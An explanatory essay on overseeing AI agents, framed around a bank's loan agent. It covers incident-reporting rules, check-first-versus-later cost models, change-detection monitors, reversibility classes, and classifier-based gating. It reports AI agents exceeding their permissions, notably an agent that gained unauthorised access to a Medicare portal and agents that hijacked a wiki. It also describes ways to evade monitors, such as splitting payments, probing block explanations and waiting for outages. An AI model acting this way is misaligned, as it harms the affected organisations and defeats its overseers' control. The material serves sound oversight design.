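Private submission can slow a trade. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If the companies that receive a private transaction assemble 80% of the blocks, the trader waits for 1.25 blocks on average instead of one, or about three seconds longer. Sending the transaction to fewer companies makes a leak less likely but lengthens the wait.

With an encrypted queue, a trader doesn't have to trust any single recipient. The trader encrypts the transaction, the network fixes its place in the order, and a group of key holders then decrypts it together. By the time anyone can read the transaction, it is too late to trade ahead of it. The extra step takes time, and if too few key holders respond, the transaction has to wait.

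The public also can no longer see what is about to happen, so nobody can screen an encrypted transaction for fraud before the network has fixed its place in the order. Private routes make later investigation harder too. Heimbach and colleagues could not link 37% of the Ethereum victims to any known auction, and they could count the attacks only because completed trades on a blockchain remain public. Keeping a plan secret until it has been carried out and then publishing the result preserves much of the observability while removing most of the opportunity to front-run.

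### What carries over to other AI systems

The bank's loan agent could use the simplest trading controls almost unchanged, such as a cap on the size of each payment, a limit on payments per hour and a kill switch. The vendors' nanosecond figures don't apply to screening a model's outputs, because a classifier has to interpret text.

Competition over speed could also tempt banks to drop checks, as it tempted trading firms. If every bank's agent had to pass the same check at the credit bureau, no bank could answer its customers sooner by skipping it. The bots on Base also suggest that a bank might vary which applicants receive an extra document check, because a fraudster who sends enough applications could learn its agent's routine without access to any log.

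The costs will be much harder to measure outside trading. The pension fund can compare what it paid with the price before it started buying. A bank whose document rules leak sees only some extra bad loans, perhaps months later, and has to guess how many the leak caused. Few other settings have rivals who react within milliseconds. A fraudster may need days to exploit what he has seen, which gives the bank time to change its rules if it finds out about the leak.

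## Reporting incidents while still dealing with them

Suppose the bank's agent emails loan documents to the wrong applicants. The three engineers who understand the agent have to stop it, work out which applicants it confused, and find the fault. They are also the only people who know enough to report the incident.

If they report it that night, they may say that 40 applicants are affected when the true number is 400. The report would also describe an unrepaired fault, which a fraudster could use if the report leaked. If they wait until they are certain, the applicants won't know to watch for misuse of their details, and other banks that rent the same agent will keep running it.

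A rough calculation shows what waiting can cost. If 200 banks rent the agent, and the fault has a 0.1% chance per day of causing a similar incident at each, every day of silence leads on average to

$$200 \times 0.001 = 0.2\ \text{further incidents}$$

That makes three over 15 days. A short notice might take one engineer an hour. The balance changes if the first report has to be complete, if several authorities each want their own version, or if attackers can read it.

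### Deadlines and what triggers them

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the bank already has to report a leak of personal data to the authorities within 72 hours where feasible, but it can supply the details in phases.

The AI Act will add another reporting requirement for high-risk systems, which would apply to the bank from December 2027. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident. It has at most 15 days, counted from when it learned of the incident or, in some cases, from when the deployer did. The first report can be incomplete if a complete one follows.

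The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. An engineer who wants to retrain the agent to find the fault therefore has a reason to send a short notice early. The wording doesn't seem to prohibit her from switching the agent off before then.

In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on these reports and a reporting template (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to the law firm Freshfields, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it can't reach the provider, for instance because the provider hasn't answered within 24 hours. The bank therefore needs to be able to report by itself. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, explains that where a sector already has equivalent reporting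 rules, Article 73 would cover only violations of fundamental rights. Banks already report serious technology failures under separate EU rules, so Article 73 might add little for them beyond requiring reports of incidents such as discrimination between applicants.

The draft guidance does not cover the most powerful general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). Their providers report to the Commission's AI Office under Article 55, which requires only that they do so "without undue delay". Fortune (2026) gives the limits as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents, but these come from a code of practice that companies can choose to sign.

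California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the largest models, not to a bank that pays to use one. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Confidentiality | Incomplete first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, which informs the Commission | Authorities must protect confidential information | Allowed |
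| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Similar harms from a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Same | Allowed, with updates at least every four weeks |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Developer may amend it |
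| New York, RAISE Act | Largely follows California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Modelled on California | Modelled on California |

Reporting deadlines apply only to incidents that meet a law's threshold for reporting. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies a key problem with the European rules, which is that what counts as "serious" is hard to judge uniformly. In California, an agent's break-in to another organisation's computers would often fall below the threshold if nobody was hurt.

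### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending while it was training and testing an experimental internal model. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

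Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. In Australian time, the delays were:

| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not noticed the access | 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew, but had not told the Australian government | 29 days |
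| 10 to 11 September | OpenAI's email sat unread | 35.5 hours |
| 11 to 15 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the weakness | 4 days |

The first period is the detection delay and the second is the reporting delay. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, so it may have noticed slightly earlier. In total, just under 83 days passed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives 84 days because it counts from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email.

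A reporting deadline could have shortened only the 29 days. If the deadline had been counted from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have brought the notice forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour limit by almost four. But probably none of the rules in the table applied, because the incident occurred outside the EU and nobody was hurt.

About two-thirds of the wait passed before OpenAI detected the access. It found the access only because it began reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face in July. By October, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

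OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring to its tests, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, credited this monitoring with letting OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. This is only one case, and the account is the company's own, but it fits the earlier figures, since a reporting deadline can't help until somebody has noticed the incident.

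Part of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, which Services Australia's staff checked once a day, although the agency has a round-the-clock security centre. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, adds that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email.

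At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Kwon called OpenAI's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had since learned to notify people even with partial information. The extra four weeks of investigation did little to help Services Australia, which still had to check the weakness itself. The agency had begun strengthening its systems by 14 September, three days after it read the email.

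### Evidence from cybersecurity

Companies have been reporting hacks under deadlines for years. In the US, the requirements depend on who receives the report. A rule the SEC adopted in 2023 gives companies listed on US stock exchanges four business days to disclose a cyberattack publicly after they decide it is "material", meaning important to investors. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) instead provides for confidential reports to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, operators of critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report a serious incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it.

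Five banking associations asked the SEC in May 2025 to withdraw its rule. They argued that it forces victims to publicise attacks they are still fighting, and that criminals use it for extortion. In November 2023, before companies had to comply, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the lending software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the gang's attack.

Companies also object to the work of reporting, particularly when they have to report the same event to several authorities. In a 2023 report to Congress, the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. *A harder target*, by geomastery, says Australia's Department of Home Affairs concedes in a review that compliance reporting takes scarce security staff away from incident response.

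The SEC replies that companies can follow its rule while still responding to an attack. The four days start when a company decides that the attack is material, although it may not delay that decision unreasonably. The company doesn't have to publish technical details that would impede its repairs, and it can add missing facts later. The US Attorney General can also delay publication if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Supporters of confidential reports add that an agency that hears from many victims can recognise a common attack and warn others. These replies answer the objection about exposure better than the one about duplicate forms, which a single shared form would address more directly.

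Neither side has much direct evidence about whether short deadlines slow a response. The closest measurements concern software flaws, which researchers usually handle through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately, then publishes the details when a repair is ready or an agreed deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives makers 90 days to prepare a repair.

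*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publicly disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, though its disclosure deadline may not be the reason.

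Publication helps attackers too. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that became public immediately with flaws whose finders first told only a few parties. Attacks on the first group began sooner and reached more targets, although the total volume of attacks was no higher. Together, these studies support immediately telling the people who can repair or defend a system, and telling the public somewhat later. They don't measure how much reporting distracts a team during an emergency.

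OpenAI's email to Services Australia resembled a coordinated disclosure, which may be why it went to the tip-off address. Kwon said staff had treated the matter as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. But someone who finds a weakness usually hasn't used it to take data. Services Australia had to investigate an intrusion as well as close a gap, so the report was more urgent than an ordinary tip.

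### Reporting in stages

Staged reporting lets an operator send a warning while it is still useful and explain the incident later, after there has been time to investigate. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, already works this way. An operator sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The authority should respond to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and give advice if the operator asks for it.

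For the bank's misdirected emails, the stages might be:

| Stage | Recipients | Contents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief confidential notice | Regulator, the agent's provider and affected applicants | What happened, who may be affected, how they can protect themselves, and whom to contact | Within a day |
| Full account | Regulator and provider | Cause, confirmed numbers and repairs | Within a month, with corrections in between |
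| Publication | Everyone | What went wrong, without personal data or details of unrepaired faults | After the repair, or by a fixed date |

The first notice should say which details are guesses, so that the bank can correct "about 40 applicants" to 400 without seeming to have misled anyone. The provider can then warn the other 199 banks without naming the first. A notice that goes only to a regulator may not protect anyone. If OpenAI had filed a confidential report in California on 12 August, Services Australia would have learned of the weakness only if somebody had passed it on.

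Australia is now deciding how to write a rule for reporting AI incidents. In November 2026, CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that the country would require AI companies to report immediately when their models "go rogue". The recommendation behind the announcement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told an October hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

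A second recommendation is to explore protections for companies that report, modelled on Australia's existing limits on how the authorities may use information shared by victims of cyberattacks. A third is to consider criminal penalties for developers that don't take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. These two could conflict. Kwon agreed that the Medicare access might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't written, but a company that fears prosecution will want its lawyers to study a notice before its engineers send it. Barring the use of the first notice in court, while still allowing prosecution for the underlying conduct, would reduce that delay without giving the company immunity.

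Confidentiality also makes it harder for the public to check whether companies and regulators are doing their jobs. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki but, according to Fortune, the Commission would not say when it received the report. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported it on time. Project Zero has tried a compromise since July 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline for publishing the details, but nothing technical. A regulator could similarly publish the date of each incident report straight away, which would help attackers very little.

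## Deciding what to check first and what to check later

After an incident like the misdirected emails, the bank has to decide which of its agent's actions should wait for a check in future. Making every action wait would delay every applicant, but if no action waits, bank statements will sometimes go to the wrong people. For each kind of action, the bank needs to compare the loss that checking first would prevent with the delay and wrongful refusals it would cause.

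### A rule for a single action

Suppose the bank will run the same check either way and only has to decide whether the agent waits for the result. Waiting pays when

$$p \times r \times L > d \times c + (1 - p) \times q \times F$$

where

- $p$ is the chance that the action is harmful
- $r$ is the share of harmful actions the check catches
- $L$ is the extra loss if the bank finds the harm later instead of preventing it
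- $d$ is the delay in seconds, and $c$ is the cost of each second
- $q$ is the false alarm rate
- $F$ is the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless action.

The left side is the average loss that waiting prevents. The check saves the bank $L$ only when the action is harmful and the check catches it. The right side is the average cost of waiting. Waiting delays every action, and the check also wrongly blocks a few of the harmless ones. Computing costs don't appear because the bank pays them whether or not it waits.

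$L$ covers only the extra loss from finding out late. If the bank can get a mistaken payment back the next day, $L$ is the cost of recovering it, however large the payment was.

In this invented example, one action in 10,000 is harmful. An automated check takes two seconds, catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks one in 1,000 harmless ones. Each second of delay costs one cent, and each wrongful block costs $20.

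| Action | Check | Average loss prevented | Average cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment; late discovery costs $50,000 | Automated, 2 seconds | $4.00 | $0.04 | Check first |
| Reversible edit; late discovery costs $5 | Automated, 2 seconds | $0.0004 | $0.04 | Check later |
| The same payment | Human approval, 10 minutes | $5.00 at most | $6.00 for delay alone | Don't require approval |

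With these figures, the automated check should come first whenever late discovery would cost more than about $500.

Human approval isn't worth its cost for this payment, even if the employee catches every mistake. It makes much more sense for payments that the automated check has flagged. The check would flag about one payment in 900, and about 7% of the flagged payments would be harmful. An employee who caught 80% of the harmful ones would prevent an average loss of nearly $3,000 per flagged payment, and the wait would still cost $6.

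Anthropic has published real values for two of the terms, from its tests of Claude Code's auto mode. The first stage of the cascade, used alone, missed 6.6% of risky actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. The full cascade missed 17% of risky actions but blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. If the bank's check had these error rates and its other costs stayed the same, the full cascade would be the better choice for the $50,000 payment. The first stage alone would be better once late discovery cost more than about $156,000, because a missed harm would then outweigh many false alarms. The test included so few risky actions that the crossover could easily be at a different amount.

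The bank can also make each false alarm less disruptive. When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and lets it look for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. If each alarm ended the run instead, about 55% of harmless 200-action runs would fail at a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule counts every second of delay equally, which is wrong near a hard deadline. If a loan has to reach a house seller's lawyer by 3 p.m., a two-minute delay matters little at noon, but at 2:59 it could mean the buyer loses the house. To estimate the expected loss from delay in such cases, the bank should multiply the value of the whole transaction by the chance that the check finishes too late. The average check time is a poor guide to that chance, since a check that usually takes two seconds may occasionally take ten minutes.

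The bank also won't know exactly how often its agent makes harmful payments, but it can work out how common harm would have to be for waiting to be worthwhile. That threshold is about one in a million for the $50,000 payment and about one in 100 for the $5 edit. The guess of one in 10,000 could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost 100 in either direction without changing either decision.

A better estimate matters mostly for actions near the $500 line, and it takes a lot of data. The bank would need about 30,000 payments without a harmful one to be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful payments was below one in 10,000. It may also lack the necessary records. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a report from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, finds that today's agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records companies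 need for monitoring. Even a good average can mislead because faults cluster. For example, a bad software update could make every payment harmful for an afternoon.

Attackers adapt to the rule. If the bank checks first only when late discovery would cost more than $500, a fraudster can split one large payment into many small ones. The bank therefore has to add up related payments before applying the rule. The share of attacks a check catches also depends on who is attacking. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Attackers who studied the stronger version might push the rate up again.

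Finally, some harms, such as a death or unlawful discrimination, have no sensible price. Others, such as a loss that closes a bank, are too large for thousands of good days to offset. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats these cases separately. It argues that later detection and attempts at reversal are "provably insufficient" when a harm is irreversible and could exceed the risk a firm is willing to accept. On this view, the firm must either deny the agent the permission it would need or send the action through a separate process with its own authorisation and no agent. The proof depends on the paper's model, but the basic point holds without it, because a measure that starts working only after a loss can't keep that loss below a limit.

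### How quickly a later check can notice

If the agent doesn't wait for a check, the loss depends on how soon a monitor detects that something has gone wrong. Statisticians study this problem as quickest detection. A monitor receives one observation after another, and at some unknown moment their pattern changes. The monitor should raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it.

A standard method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", keeps a running score. At each step it divides the probability of the observation if the agent had gone wrong by its probability if the agent were working normally, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score. An observation three times as likely from a faulty agent adds about 1.1, and one half as likely subtracts about 0.7. The score never falls below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

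The mathematician Gary Lorden gave the problem its classical form in 1971. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, explains that he measured false alarms by the average time between them, and judged a method by its expected delay in the worst case. When false alarms are rare, the shortest delay that any method can achieve is roughly

$$\text{expected delay} \approx \frac{\ln G}{D}$$

Here $G$ is the average number of steps between false alarms, and $D$ is the average evidence each step provides after the change, on the same logarithmic scale as the score. Statisticians call $D$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, identifies it as important to the trade-off between delay and false alarms. One way to understand the formula is that the monitor must collect $\ln G$ units of evidence before it can safely raise an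 alarm, and it collects $D$ units per step.

With one false alarm per 10,000 steps and 0.5 units of evidence per step, the delay is

$$\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{0.5} \approx 18\ \text{steps}$$

The bank's agent takes two seconds per step, so that delay is about 37 seconds. Doubling the evidence per step halves the delay to about nine steps. To get the same improvement by allowing more false alarms, the bank would have to accept one every 100 steps instead of one every 10,000. For an application with 200 steps, that means two false alarms per application instead of one per 50 applications.

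Observing an agent in more detail can make a faster response possible. A monitor that receives only the names of the agent's tool calls gets little evidence from each step. If it also receives the contents of those calls, or the agent's reasoning, it may detect a problem in fewer steps.

Faster detection also reduces the number of actions that have to wait for a check. Suppose a fault makes the agent corrupt one record per step, and each record costs $30 to repair. With a detection delay of 18 steps, the damage is $540, which is above the $500 line, so the bank should check first. If the delay falls to nine steps, the damage is $270, and the bank can let the agent carry on.

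Real monitors take much longer to raise an alarm than the theoretical minimum. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to hallucinations, passages in which a language model makes things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detector took 11.5 tokens on the hallucinations it caught, about nine times as long. The average hallucinated passage in the data lasted about 11 tokens, so a typical alarm would come as the passage was ending. At that false-alarm rate, the detector also missed about three-quarters of the hallucinations.

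Itkin then gave the detector more data by having the model answer the same question five more times and measuring how much the answers disagreed. This added real evidence, but the detector did not become faster, because its single running score did not use the new information. These results come from one preprint with one set of texts, so the exact delays may not carry over to other monitors.

Anthropic found that its auto mode classifier did worse on a test of risky actions when it could also read the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and that the agent's account of its actions influenced the verdict. The classifier now sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. So before the bank gives a monitor more data, it should test whether the extra data helps the monitor detect problems sooner.

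*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a minimum delay for any monitor that works for a fixed period. The minimum depends on the chances of a false alarm and of late detection that the operator will accept. If the bank needs an alarm sooner than that, it has to find better evidence, accept more errors or delay the action.

### Sorting actions by reversibility

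A bank can't calculate the rule afresh for every tool call, so it needs categories. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, proposes three factors for deciding how much monitoring an agent needs:

- the stakes of its actions
- how easily somebody can reverse them
- its "affordances", or what its design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

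Under the rule, stakes and reversibility determine how much is lost when a failure is discovered late. Giving a system greater affordances makes failures more likely and harder to catch. The report classifies financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.

Srikumar, the first author of that report, and Nguyen make a similar recommendation for whole deployments. They say companies now decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs much less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loans.

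Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer a finer classification for individual tool calls, with five classes from R0 to R4. R0 covers calls that only read data. An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists.
2. The agent, or whoever it acts for, can restore that state without anybody else's help.
3. No outsider has seen the change, received it or acted on it.

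R2 allows a small remaining difference that the user accepts. R4 includes anything the agent deliberately sends to outsiders, even if it can delete the message later, and any call the software doesn't recognise. By default, the software asks for approval in classes R2 to R4 and applies the user's ordinary settings to the others.

Waghmare and Sufi put 68% of 536 existing tools in class R0 or R1. These labels are drafts, and people can reasonably disagree about them. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 148 labels with an AI system's help and agreed with only 75, choosing a stricter class for most of the others.

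The pair also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their software would have asked for approval. It would have stopped all 29 harmful actions that they could trace to an attack, while a simpler policy based on whether a tool reads or writes would have stopped 18. Their software would have caught the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since a web address can carry data out. In the 1,209 harmless runs, their software would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler policy 1,895 times. On this evidence, sorting actions by reversibility can direct approvals to riskier actions, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of approvals.

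Software can also make an irreversible action reversible by saving a copy first. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot before an agent overwrites or deletes a file, or writes to a database. The paper still recommends human approval for irreversible actions with outside effects.

Restoring a snapshot can erase correct changes made after it was taken. If the agent corrupts an applicant's address at noon and an employee corrects her phone number at one o'clock, restoring the copy of her record saved before the agent's change erases the employee's correction. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, restoring the whole file also erased later work. A method that merged the two versions kept later changes in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits unresolved.

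Whether an action is reversible can also depend on when it is taken. In auto mode, Claude Code edits files within a project without a classifier check, because programmers can review the changes through version control, which keeps earlier versions. But a command that discards unsaved changes may delete a day's work or nothing at all, so Anthropic gives the classifier the project's current state before it evaluates such a command.

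### Limits set in advance

A preset limit adds almost no delay, and the bank can use one without estimating how likely each harm is. If the agent can't pay more than $5,000 in a day, the bank's daily loss from those payments can't exceed $5,000, even if the monitor misses every bad one.

Claude Code lets users write "deny" rules, which block an action in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts (Anthropic documents these modes). In auto mode, the classifier should also never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

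But a fixed limit also blocks legitimate exceptions. Some applicants will qualify for a loan of more than $5,000, and the bank needs another way to pay them.

### Working while the check runs

A check delays the agent only if the agent has nothing else useful to do. If it can do other work in the meantime, the delay is

$$\max(0,\ \text{time for the check} - \text{time for the other work})$$

For example, the bank's agent could spend 12 seconds drafting the loan agreement while a 10-second check runs on a credit report. If the check passes, the applicant has lost no time. If it fails, the bank throws the draft away. With one false alarm in 1,000, it would rarely waste a draft.

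The other work must have no effect outside the bank until the check has passed. A draft is suitable because nobody else has seen it, but a second credit search isn't, since it may leave a mark on the applicant's file that other lenders can see.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes streaming a reply while a filter checks it. This is only a partial example, because the service can't take back segments it has already released. An agent that keeps its work private until the check ends avoids that problem.

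### Holding only the final commitment

Many tasks consist of long preparation followed by a single step that affects the outside world. Running a two-second check before each of the bank agent's 200 calls would add 400 seconds to the application, while checking only the payment would add two seconds. Similarly, in Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a plan but normally can't edit the code until the user has approved the plan.

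Facts can change between approval and payment. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that monitors reversible work, refers doubtful irreversible steps to a person, and checks that an approval is still valid just before the action. In its example, a revision involving $7,200 arrives after the system has allowed a payment, so the system cancels the approval and holds or escalates the payment. The bank needs the same safeguard in case an applicant changes her account number while a payment is waiting.

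For medium-risk actions, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests notifying the user and allowing a short time to cancel, such as 30 seconds. This limits the delay, but the action goes ahead if the user doesn't respond. At the bank's invented prices, the delay costs 30 cents. If an employee noticed only 5% of harmful actions in time, the window would be worth its cost only if discovering a harmful action late cost more than $60,000. The window would be worth much more if an automated check ran during those 30 seconds.

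### When the monitor is down

Every blocking check needs a rule for what happens if no answer comes. A system that "fails closed" stops the action, and one that "fails open" lets it through. Claude Code and Microsoft's filter take opposite approaches:

| System | What happens if the check gives no answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode, with the check on Anthropic's servers | Denies the action |
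| Microsoft's content filter for Azure OpenAI | Completes the request without filtering and includes an error message in the response |

Microsoft's filter also lets text through unfiltered if it can't finish in time, so it may stop protecting users when the service is busiest. Microsoft advises developers to look for the error message, but if they don't, nobody will notice the failure. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that explains which documents count as proof of income, but it would be a poor choice for payments.

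How long the bank should wait when the monitor is down depends on how common harmful payments are during outages. At their usual rate, the check on the $50,000 payment prevents an average loss of $4, which is what a 400-second delay costs at one cent per second. By the rule, the bank would do better to pay without checking if the outage lasted longer than that. But a fraudster might wait for an outage, or cause one. If harmful payments became ten times as common while the monitor was down, it would be worth waiting more than an hour.

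The bank could hold large payments for an employee while letting the agent continue with reversible work and make small payments within a preset cap. Claude Code has a similar fallback, which sends its actions to a separate classifier if Anthropic's servers don't review a session at all. Stopping all work isn't always safe, as Waymo cars showed when they stood still at dark traffic lights.

### Who sees the thresholds

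A regulator may need to know the $500 threshold, but a fraudster who knew it could exploit it. The bank could tell the public which kinds of action it checks, give the exact amounts only to the regulator and its own monitoring staff, and publish old thresholds after changing them, much as bond dealers publish large trades late.

Hiding a threshold works only for a while if people can test it. A hijacked agent could use auto mode's explanations of its blocks to look for a gap, although auto mode switches back to manual approval after repeated blocks, which limits how much the agent can learn by trying. The bank could similarly limit how many applications one person can submit in a week.

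Keeping some information from the people who build the monitor can also make sense. Apollo Research showed Anthropic some of its successful attacks but kept another set secret. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on the secret set. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Because Anthropic had never seen these attacks, the improvement can't have come from tuning the classifier to them.

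The records the monitor uses also need limits. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a common format for agent records that includes, from the start, rules on what the records contain, who can see them and how long they are kept. With such rules, the bank could give its monitor the full text of an application for the few minutes needed to process it, while an analyst studying rejection rates a year later would receive only totals.
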